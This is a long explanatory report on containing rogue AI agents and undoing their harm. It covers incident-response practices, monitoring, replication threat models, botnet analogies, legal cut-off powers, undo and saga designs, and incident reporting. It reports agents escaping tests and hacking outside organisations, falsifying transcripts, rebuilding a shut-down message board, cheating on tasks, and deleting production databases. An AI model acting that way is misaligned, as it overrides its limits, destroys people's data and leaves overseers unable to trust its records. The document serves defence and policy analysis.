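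Practice 2 prepares the organisation and its staff, who should agree on what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, and then run drills. They also need a way for outsiders to report trouble, because the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did. The agencies also want independent auditors involved. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. An established firm probably knows more about rebuilding a network but may have less experience interpreting a model's written reasoning, so a company could reasonably hire both kinds.

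### Noticing that an agent is out

Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. AI companies produce far more records than people can read. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that these companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests. The agencies caution against relying only on AI monitors, according to Johnson.

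An operator can validate a monitor by staging a harmless breach and timing how long someone takes to respond. Securing the monitor includes keeping the logs where the agent can't change them. This is a practical concern because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts.

Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading AI companies say hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. This is speculation, but the wide range suggests that the companies' monitoring can't establish how many there were.

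In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an essay for the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that the companies quickly locked down their agents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. This is Verma's main criticism of the companies' response. In Verma's view, nobody can contain what they can't see. That is a little too strong, because a list of approved addresses restrains an agent even when nobody is watching it. But an operator with no detection won't know when the list has failed, and will probably go on trusting it.

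### Stopping the agent and starting again

Practice 5 (collect, retain and analyse evidence) can conflict with practice 6 (mitigate and shut down the undesired activity). Wiping a machine removes the agent's programs, but also destroys the record of which passwords the agent took and where it sent files. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had taken over, it also wiped the agents' message board. An operator can usually preserve the evidence by disconnecting the machine and copying its disk before wiping it. If the agent is still harming someone and there is no quick way to disconnect it, stopping it should take priority over preserving evidence.

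The agencies advise operators to write down how they will respond to each kind of incident and to build software that can do so automatically. According to Johnson, they also want executives to be told about the risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Only an executive should be able to restart a test, but the engineer on duty should be able to stop one without approval. Pausing a test overnight wastes some computing time, whereas an escaped agent can do a lot of damage by morning.

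Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped again soon after the company resumed its hacking tests.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule, under which developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risks. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Even a rough safety case would have helped in July if it had required staff to explain how the agents took over the service and why they couldn't do it again.

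### What a copy needs when nobody will switch it off

The seven practices rely on an operator who wants to stop the agent. There may be no such operator if someone steals a model's weights, an agent copies the weights to outside servers, or someone deliberately releases an agent that runs on a model anyone can download. Responders then have to cut off what the agent needs.

| Need | Who can cut it off | Main gap |
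|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, while they are still on its servers; later, websites that offer them for download | Nobody can recall copies that others already hold |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and the owners of hijacked machines | An agent may use false names and several companies |
| Money | Banks, card networks and cryptocurrency exchanges | No company can freeze bitcoin held outside an exchange |
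| Credentials | The services that issued them | Somebody has to notice the theft |
| Network access | Hosting companies, internet providers and domain registries | Some providers ignore complaints from abroad |

Controlling access to computing power is probably the best way to contain a rogue agent. The most capable models need expensive specialised chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners know how heavily each customer uses them. Trying to control a model's weights is the worst option once they have leaked, and was never possible for openly released models.

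### Can agents live on their own yet?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes AI agents that acquire resources, multiply and hide in small clusters of computers. METR judged that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut these clusters down, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. METR nevertheless gave low priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and chose to concentrate on broader abilities, such as how well an agent adapts and works by itself.

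In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the separate steps of self-replication with RepliBench, a set of tasks that cover obtaining weights, computing power and money, and continuing to run. It concluded that the five models it tested didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. They could do many of the steps, including renting cloud computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. Those models are now more than a year and a half old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

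In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk of "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run on a company's computers without its permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments.

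A rogue agent probably has a mundane motive, which is to convince people that it has solved a problem. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards models for this, which gives them a reason to grab more computing power when the problem is hard. METR saw agents cheat routinely on its hardest tasks.

A small rogue deployment runs on the company's own machines, so the company can switch it off once it's discovered. Surviving outside the company is harder, because the agent has to pay for computers or steal them. The July agents managed part of this a few months later, when they obtained other people's credentials and stored files in an outside account, but OpenAI was paying for the computers they ran on.

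### How fast would defenders have to work?

The number of copies could grow quickly if each one earned more than it cost. For example, a copy that rents a server for $40 a day and earns $60 a day from online work or fraud would save $20 a day, so after two days it could pay for the first day of another copy. If every copy did the same, the number would double every two days.

A thousand copies would become 1,414 by the next day. Defenders would have to remove 414 of them, or about 29%, merely to get back to 1,000. If the number doubles every T days, the share they must remove each day to hold it steady is:

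share = 1 − 2^(−1/T)

| Copies double every | Share to remove each day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% |
| 2 days | 29% |
| 4 days | 16% |
| 7 days | 9% |
| 30 days | 2% |

If a rogue agent had 1,000 copies and their number doubled every two days, removing 20% of them a day would only slow the growth, and the number would still double in less than six days. Removing 40% a day would eliminate all the copies in about six weeks. But if defenders stopped with one copy left, there would be 1,000 again 20 days later.

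Verma's concern about detection matters a great deal here. If defenders could find only a quarter of the copies each day and removed all of those, the total would still grow by 6% a day.

Cutting off money also affects copies that nobody has found. If banks and payment companies made fraud harder and reduced each copy's income to $50 a day, a copy would need four days to pay for another, and the share of copies that must be removed each day to stop their growth would fall from 29% to 16%. At $40 a day the copies couldn't multiply, and below that they would eventually run out of money. This wouldn't work against copies on hijacked computers, which pay no rent.

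Real growth would be less regular, because copies would compete for the same chips and victims, and many would fail. An agent also won't multiply unless it has that goal or is told to, and the main goal of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was to pass a test.

### What worms and botnets can teach

Defenders have fought self-spreading software before. A worm copies itself from one computer to another, and a botnet is a group of infected computers that a criminal controls. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers, even though Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier for the flaw the worm used.

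Computers infected with the Conficker worm checked 250 web addresses a day for new instructions. Researchers worked out the formula that generated the addresses, and a coalition of technology companies and internet registries reserved them before the criminals behind the worm could use them. The criminals then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across the domains of more than 100 countries. The coalition persuaded registries around the world to help and largely kept the criminals from using the network of infected computers. It didn't remove the worm from those computers, and Microsoft still found Conficker on 1.7 million of them at the end of 2011.

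In January 2021, police seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet used to deliver other criminals' software. That April they used Emotet's own update system to remove it from infected machines, but criminals had rebuilt the botnet by November.

Both cases suggest that companies can work together to contain something that nobody can eradicate. They also show that containment may have to continue for years, because some owners never repair their machines and some criminals start again.

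Rogue agents differ from these botnets in several ways. A highly capable model needs far more computing power than the home computers on which Conficker ran unnoticed, so its copies are easier to find and its growth is more expensive. Other differences make an agent harder to contain. Conficker's creators had to write a new version whenever defenders blocked the old one, but an agent could change its own methods within minutes. Emotet's machines depended on servers that the police could seize, whereas each copy of an agent can make its own decisions. If the copies coordinate through a shared message board, as OpenAI's agents did, defenders could seize the board, but OpenAI's agents set up a new one within days of losing the first.

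### Who can order a cut-off?

A cloud company can usually suspend a customer under its terms of service, without a court order. This is the fastest way to stop a copy of a rogue agent running on the company's servers, but the company needs a reason to suspect that customer. If it suspends the wrong customer, it may take an honest business offline.

Courts can compel companies that don't act voluntarily. Microsoft has repeatedly won US court orders to take over web addresses that botnets used. Since 2016, a US judge has been able to issue a single warrant covering hacked computers in many districts. In 2021, with a court's permission, the FBI removed intruders' access tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers, in many cases before the owners knew the tools were there. A judge could plausibly authorise a similar operation against an agent running on hijacked computers.

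Some governments have wider emergency powers over networks. A British minister can have a communications provider's service suspended to protect public safety or national security. A 1934 US law lets the president close communications facilities during war or the threat of war, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers the internet.

None of these powers extends to servers in an uncooperative country. No international body can order a company to switch off a rogue agent, so police have to ask their foreign counterparts for help, and a formal request can take months. If the number of copies of an agent doubled every two days, one copy would become more than 30,000 in a month. Even within one country, it may be unclear who should act first. After its workshop on incident management, NIST said it still had to clarify how developers, deployers and users should coordinate and what each is responsible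 for.

RAND, a US research organisation, has tested how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive.

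Participants in an exercise about an invented attack favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. Many thought that current capabilities were insufficient and that the agents might have spread too far for any effective response. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan ready before the crisis. The exercise provides little evidence of how likely such an attack is, but it suggests that officials could lose days working out whom to blame while the agents kept copying themselves.

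### Could governments stop an agent everywhere at once?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, considers an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The paper examines three extreme measures a government could in principle take quickly and on its own.

The least destructive option is a specialised AI built to fight the rogue one, which sounds like the defensive agents already in use. To reach every copy, it would probably have to enter computers without their owners' consent and work faster than people could supervise. It might damage those computers or become a second system that nobody could stop.

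Governments could also try to shut down the internet, for example by interfering with the protocols that let separate networks exchange data. 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that this might be practically impossible because the internet has so many cables and so much redundancy. A successful shutdown would disrupt payments, hospitals and the communications that responders need. Copies of the agent that already had the model weights and a power supply could keep running on their own machines until the connection returned.

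The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. When the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962, the pulse knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 900 miles away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also disable power grids and water systems, and another nuclear-armed country might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

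RAND found none of the three options reliable. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) reports that all of them involve great uncertainty, catastrophic collateral damage and severe practical obstacles. These conclusions apply to an AI that has already spread worldwide. While a rogue agent exists as only one copy on a rented server, the cloud company can stop it by closing the account.

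## Can an agent's actions be reversed?

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as deleting the bakery's invoices, ordering flour or emailing customers. The owner can undo some of these actions completely. For the rest, she may need to take a new action that offsets the earlier one, called a compensating action, or she may have no remedy.

| Kind of action | Example | What remains afterwards |
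|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | The agent deletes an invoice, and the owner restores the file from a copy | Nothing, if nobody needed the file in the meantime |
| Can only be offset | The agent orders flour by mistake, and the mill takes it back and refunds the price less a £40 fee | The fee, and some wasted work at both businesses |
| Final | The agent emails the customer list to a stranger | The stranger has the list |

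Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a true undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever the agent acts for must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider must have seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a message after a stranger has read it fails the last condition.

They also rated 536 tools that agents can use, where a tool is a single operation such as deleting a file. Most only read information. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 as irreversible and only 31 as fully restorable. These ratings are drafts, and even people who work on the question disagree about what counts as undone. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with an AI system's help, 75 ratings stayed the same and 67 moved to a class that is harder to reverse.

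Actions are hard to classify by reversibility partly because the same action can be reversible one day and not another. The owner of a leaked password can prevent harm by replacing it before anyone uses it, but she can't replace her customers' leaked home addresses. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

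### Snapshots, staged changes and sagas

The simplest technical way to undo an agent's actions is with a snapshot, a copy of some files or a database at one moment. Software makes the copy before the agent acts, keeps it where the agent can't alter it, and restores it if the owner rejects the result.

Restoring an old copy of a file also erases any useful work done since that copy was made. Suppose an agent garbles a bakery's price list at 9 a.m., an employee adds a new cake at 10, and the owner restores the old copy at 11. This removes the garbled text but also the cake's entry. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased a later edit every time. A program that compared the versions and removed only the agent's changes kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph. If both edits had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

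Staging an agent's changes avoids the need to undo them. The software holds the changes in a waiting area, shows the owner what would be different, and applies them only after she approves. If she rejects them, it discards them. Gmail does something similar when it holds an email for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it.

Neither method helps much when a job involves several companies, because the bakery can't take a snapshot of the mill's systems. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, originally for long-running database work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long job into small transactions and gives each one a compensating operation. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating operations for the completed steps in reverse order.

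Suppose the bakery's agent is arranging a stall at a food festival:

| Step | Compensating action | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rent the stall for £300 | Cancel the stall | £50 |
| 2. Open an account with a van hire firm | Close the account | Nothing |
| 3. Pay the firm a £120 deposit | Ask for the deposit back | £30 |
| 4. Order £400 of flour | Return the flour | £40 |
| 5. Get a food permit from the council | None needed, because the council refuses | Nothing |

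After the refusal, the agent returns the flour, recovers the deposit, closes the account and cancels the stall, and the bakery is £120 worse off. The order matters because if the account is closed first, there may be nowhere to send the deposit. The table leaves out announcing the stall to customers because there is no good way to reverse it. The agent should make the announcement only after every step that could fail has succeeded.

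*SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to AI agents. It records which steps depend on which, so that if the van booking fails, the agent can look for another van without giving up the stall. *Robust Agent Compensation* objects that SagaLLM relies for some of this work on prompting a language model, which may make things up. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery sequence before the agent acts and shows it to whoever has to approve the action. Planning recovery beforehand seems more useful for the bakery's owner, because she could still stop an announcement when she learned that it couldn't be taken back.

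### From an early design to measured results

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described an early system for undoing agents' actions. They argued that people find it easier to judge a result than to read code and predict what it will do, so the agent should act first and a person should then keep the result or reverse it.

GoEX offers two ways to reverse a change to a database or a set of files. In the first, a language model writes an undo command for each action, and the system tests both on a small copy of the data. The model may get the command wrong. In the second, the system relies on established tools. It holds a database change open until the user confirms it, or keeps old versions of files with Git, a program for tracking changes. This is more dependable but slower, and other users of the database may have to wait.

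For online services such as the messaging app Slack, GoEX keeps a list of actions and their known reversals, and a developer can limit an agent to actions on that list. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed, so GoEX limits the possible damage instead, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues published a design and working software, but no figures for how often reversals worked.

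*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any kind of rollback, and that none measured recovery.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured in October whether agents' actions can be reversed. Agents did office tasks such as renewing a subscription, first normally and then with a fault. In the main study, the remote service carried out the agent's instruction but its confirmation never arrived. For example, a bakery's agent might pay a mill £400 for flour and see only an error message. If it pays again, the mill gets £800, but if it assumes the payment went through when it didn't, the flour never comes.

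The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions. In the cases they could complete normally, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. When agents simply tried again, they duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials.

A better method is to attach a unique number to each instruction so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. On the three tasks where the service checked these numbers, the agents recovered every time without duplicating anything. But the numbers did nothing on half of the 12 tasks, because the services involved had no protection against repeats. The main study used two small open models, though Sah and colleagues saw the same gap between competence and recovery in commercial models. The fix is mostly up to the companies that run the services, since even a more capable agent can't tell whether a payment went through unless the bank offers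 a way to check.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that saves both an agent's files and its record of what it has done. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point with a summary of what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, agents with this ability succeeded more often than agents that carried on or started over. However, the system restores only the folder the agent is working in. If the agent has paid someone, returning to a point before the payment does not recover the money.

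Results from everyday use look worse. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in real work with agents.

| Feature | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved point | 27 | 1 |
| Rolling back changes | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Reading the agent's log | 25 | 7 |
| All features, including others | 128 | 19 |

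Of the remaining reports, 54 described a partial recovery, 45 described a failure, and 10 were unclear. In one case, a user undid an agent's bad edit and lost their own unsaved work in the process. In another, the software reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

These figures are not failure rates, because most of the reports come from pages where users post complaints, and users rarely report that an undo worked. More tellingly, Hapuarachchi found that none of the 38 practical systems in the study offered compensating actions for what an agent does in other companies' systems. Researchers have developed sagas for agents, but a bakery that installed one of the 38 systems would have to call the mill itself to reverse what the agent had done there.

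### Two deleted databases

In February 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the database of an online course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer who ran the platform, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). He had asked the agent to remove some duplicate resources from his cloud account. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a list, and it loaded an old list that included the live platform. Grigorev saw the agent announce the deletion, thought it sounded logical and let it go ahead.

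The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Grigorev paid Amazon for faster support. Its staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had merged two projects' infrastructure against the agent's advice, to save $5 to $10 a month.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar experience in April. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command from its AI coding agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it, causing a 30-hour outage. The hosting company, Railway, at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full.

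Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's explanation of how an agent deleted a customer's database. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a route meant for other programs, where deletion was immediate. It also had a key to the customer's entire account, which was far more access than its task needed. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to every route. It also keeps separate copies off site in case of disasters such as a fire.

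Both companies recovered because someone else held a copy that the agent couldn't reach. Neither owner had arranged this, and each spent hours not knowing whether a copy existed. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, and every night his system restores one to check that it works. This test is easy to neglect because a faulty backup can go unnoticed until someone needs it.

Restoring the data also didn't undo the 30 hours that PocketOS's customers spent without their booking system. Some owners have no spare copy to restore. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a loss of months of work that left the show unable to air.

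### When can a market cancel trades?

Financial markets had to decide which machine errors to reverse long before AI agents existed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. That evening, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel trades made between 2.40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the last price before the plunge. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades.

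Suppose a share had been worth $40. Someone who sold it for $15 (62.5% less) got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 (57.5% less) did not. Cancellation also hurt people who had relied on the trades. A trader who bought the share at $15 and resold it at $38 expected to make $23. Once the exchange cancelled his purchase, he had sold a share he didn't own, and if he had to buy another at $40 to deliver it, he lost $2.

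The exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold after the event, so nobody could have known during the crash which trades would stand. US regulators then approved fixed thresholds, which applied in the next large accident. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of those stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. The other trades stood, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

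It was arguably fair that Knight had to pay for its mistake, even though sellers in 2010 got their shares back. Most of Knight's trades took place at believable prices, and the firms on the other side had no reason to suspect an error. Cancelling the trades would have moved the loss to those firms and given other trading firms less reason to test their software. An AI agent that makes thousands of bad trades at ordinary prices would leave its owner in Knight's position.

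### Getting a payment back

Card payments are easier to reverse than most other payments. In a chargeback, the customer reports a problem to her bank, such as goods that never came or weren't as described. The bank returns her money and claims it from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller. The seller can contest the claim with evidence, and if the banks can't agree, the card network decides. Customers typically have about 120 days to start a chargeback.

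This helps if a seller deceived the agent, but not if the agent chose badly. If the mixer is too small but matches its description, the owner has to rely on the seller's returns policy.

The law separately protects customers against unauthorised payments, but it assumes that a payment comes either from the customer or from somebody who shouldn't have had access, and an agent is neither. Under Regulation E, the US rules for consumers' bank accounts, a payment isn't unauthorised if it came from a person the customer gave access to, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. How this rule applies to software is unsettled, but if a court treated agents the same way as people, a customer who gave her agent a bank login would have little protection from its mistakes.

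British law asks whether the payer consented to the payment. If she didn't, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next working day. The rule also protects very small businesses, so the bakery could use it, whereas Regulation E covers only consumers. The four £9,000 transfers would probably have different outcomes:

- **Criminal's order:** the owner never consented, so she should get the money back unless she was grossly careless with her password.
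- **Hidden text:** she can argue that she never agreed to pay the attacker, and the bank can reply that she gave her agent the login.
- **Flour deposit:** she told the agent to find cheaper flour and let it spend money, so she has a weak case.
- **Cloud payment:** she asked only for bookkeeping, so her case is better, but the bank may again point to the login.

A signed mandate would help in the last three cases, because both sides could see what she had allowed instead of arguing about what she meant when she set up the agent.

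### Is a contract made by software binding?

Even if the bank returns the deposit, the flour supplier may say that the bakery still owes it the money under their contract. Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can make a binding contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. The Act lets a person cancel an order made by mistake on an automated website if the site gave no chance to correct the error and the person reports it promptly and returns the goods. This exception covers only mistakes made by a person, so an owner whose program makes the mistake has to rely on ordinary contract law.

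The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, addressed the second case in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law generally attributes a system's actions to whoever uses it, but it doesn't let the other party rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Suppose the bakery buys 40 sacks of flour a month and its agent orders 4,000. The mill ought to realise that something is wrong, so it couldn't hold the bakery to the order. If the agent ordered 60, the mill would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the bakery would have to take them. This seems fair, since it gives the mill a reason to check unusual orders with the bakery. However, a model law has no force until a country adopts it.

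Singapore's highest court dealt with a similar mistake in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault cut its software off from outside prices, and a trading firm, B2C2, sold the currency ether there for about 250 times its market price in bitcoin. Both sides traded automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although completed trades were irreversible under its own terms.

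In 2020, the court ruled by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract. A party can escape a contract if the other side knew it was making a fundamental mistake. Because a program can't know this, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software. He had set an extreme price as a fallback and had not planned to exploit anyone's mistake. The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have let the reversal stand because any honest trader who saw the prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

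The majority's approach suits a program whose author chose its prices in advance, but is harder to apply to an AI agent, whose developer may never have thought about flour or ether. The trial judge explicitly left open how the law should treat AI that could be said to have a mind of its own. For such agents, it would be easier to answer Lord Mance's question of what a reasonable person would have thought of the deal.

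### What waiting costs

A payment that can be reversed is worth less to the recipient. If the bakery could cancel any flour order within a month, the mill would have to set money aside for cancellations, and would probably raise its prices or refuse orders from agents. The alternative is for the bakery's agent to wait before placing an order, so that the order is final once the mill receives it.

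Suppose one action in 1,000 would lose $10,000. That is an average loss of $10 an action. If a waiting period catches 80% of the bad actions, it saves $8 an action, so it's worth having as long as the delay costs less than $8. In general:

value of waiting = chance of a bad action × loss × share caught in time

A longer wait catches more mistakes, but each extra hour tends to catch fewer than the last. With invented figures for the cost of delay, the choice might look like this:

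| Wait | Bad actions caught | Saving per action | Cost of delay per action | Net gain per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | $5 | $1 | $4 |
| 1 day | 80% | $8 | $3 | $5 |
| 1 week | 90% | $9 | $12 | −$3 |

A one-day delay is best in this table, but the table counts only the cost to the agent's owner. If holding the flour for a day also costs the mill $6, the delay costs $9 in total and saves only $8. The owner may still choose it because the mill pays most of the cost.

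It also makes sense to delay some actions more than others. If one in 50 first payments to unknown recipients is bad, delaying each such payment by a day is worth $160, while a routine payment to the mill may need no delay. British law has allowed similar delays since October 2024. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can hold a payment for up to four working days while it investigates.

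The 80% figure needs the most caution, because a delay only helps if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. Railway's 48 hours should work well for deleted databases, since customers complain as soon as a website goes down. But a bakery could go a month without noticing that its agent had chosen an overpriced supplier.

### The May 2026 guidance

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) announced. The version from the Australian agency, ASD's ACSC, concludes that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and, until security practices and standards mature, should plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

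The agencies recommend sorting an agent's actions by likely impact and by how easily someone could reverse them. A person should approve any action where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent, so that an operator can go back to one that behaved well, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

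The agencies go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is sensible for the power companies and defence bodies among their readers, but it's a lot to ask of a small business that bought an agent to handle payments, and the agencies don't say how much efficiency is worth giving up. The $8 calculation is a better guide when the possible loss is limited. It doesn't work for a disclosure that could ruin someone, because no one can put a reasonable figure on that loss.

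Disclosures are also easy to miss when sorting actions, because fetching a web page looks like reading but can send information out. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval rules to recordings of agents at work, some of them under attack. A rule that required approval before any change would have paused 18 of the 29 harmful actions they could identify. A second rule, which also treated most outside connections as irreversible once the agent had read data, would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it needed nine more approvals than the first rule's 1,895. But the recordings were all of one older model, and nobody tested whether a person would have refused the harmful actions when asked.

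The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent in July told a program to use a developer's live database as a disposable test copy, and the program deleted all 22 of its tables. If the developer had asked the agent beforehand whether the step was reversible, it would probably have said that nothing of value would be lost.

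## Who informs and compensates the victims?

When nobody can reverse what an agent did, the victim needs a warning in time to limit the damage, compensation, or both. She can't limit the damage or claim compensation until she knows what happened. If a bakery's order book is empty one morning, the owner may blame a failed disk or a former employee. She has to learn that an AI agent deleted the orders, who ran it, and what else it accessed. The last is the most urgent, because if the agent also copied her passwords, she can still change them.

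Often only the operator has the information victims need. Even Hugging Face, which has a security team, took nine days to establish whose agents had attacked it, and needed a message from OpenAI to do so. According to Johnson, Google and Meta have also said that their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. If researchers are right that there were many more such escapes, some victims still don't know they were hacked. The first warning may also be incomplete. *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026) reports that both companies conceded in September that their incidents had gone further than they first reported.

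### Voluntary guidance on telling people

Practices 8 to 10 of the ten from NIST, NSA and CISA are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance sets up channels for telling the three agencies about incidents and near-misses, and calls for a root-cause analysis and a report afterwards. Hoefer expects a collection of such reports to show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Insurers could use the reports to set prices, and courts could use them to decide which failures a company should have foreseen.

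The bakery's owner would have more immediate needs. A useful notice would list the files and accounts the agent reached, when it reached them, and the passwords she should replace. It would also include whether copies of her data still exist and a phone number for help.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair, because most of the practices concern the operator's own systems and none covers compensation. But better containment also protects people from harm, and a guide to running tests safely was unlikely to settle who pays. The more serious weakness is that all ten practices are voluntary, so the operator decides whether to tell the victim anything.

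An operator has a good reason to keep quiet about an agent's failure because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report may set out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Aviation has dealt with this by separating learning from blame. US pilots can report near-misses confidentially, and lawyers can't use the federal accident investigators' reports as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can still gather the facts in other ways. The same division would suit AI agents. Keeping a report confidential does little harm if an agent nearly deleted the bakery's orders, but the owner needs to be told if the orders were actually deleted.

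The US government has not yet worked out such a system. IR 8621, NIST's November report on its May workshop, lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work and proposes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. The workshop programme, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, summarises a talk by Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University, who found that existing records of AI incidents rely on second-hand accounts and lack information about the systems involved. She recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a way to submit reports confidentially.

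Chris Meserole, who directs the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, told the workshop that people often confuse information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The difference matters to victims, because a developer could share technical lessons with its competitors and file a report with the government while the bakery heard nothing. The bakery may also be too small to feature in NIST's plans, because the opening presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed recommendations on AI misuse and malfunction that would focus particularly on national security and public safety.

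### Laws that require a report

Some reporting duties are binding, but most of them lead to a government office.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Took effect in January 2026 |
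| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Providers, to national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Originally due in August 2026; the EU moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
| CIRCIA, a US federal law | Operators of critical infrastructure, to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Final rule still pending in November |

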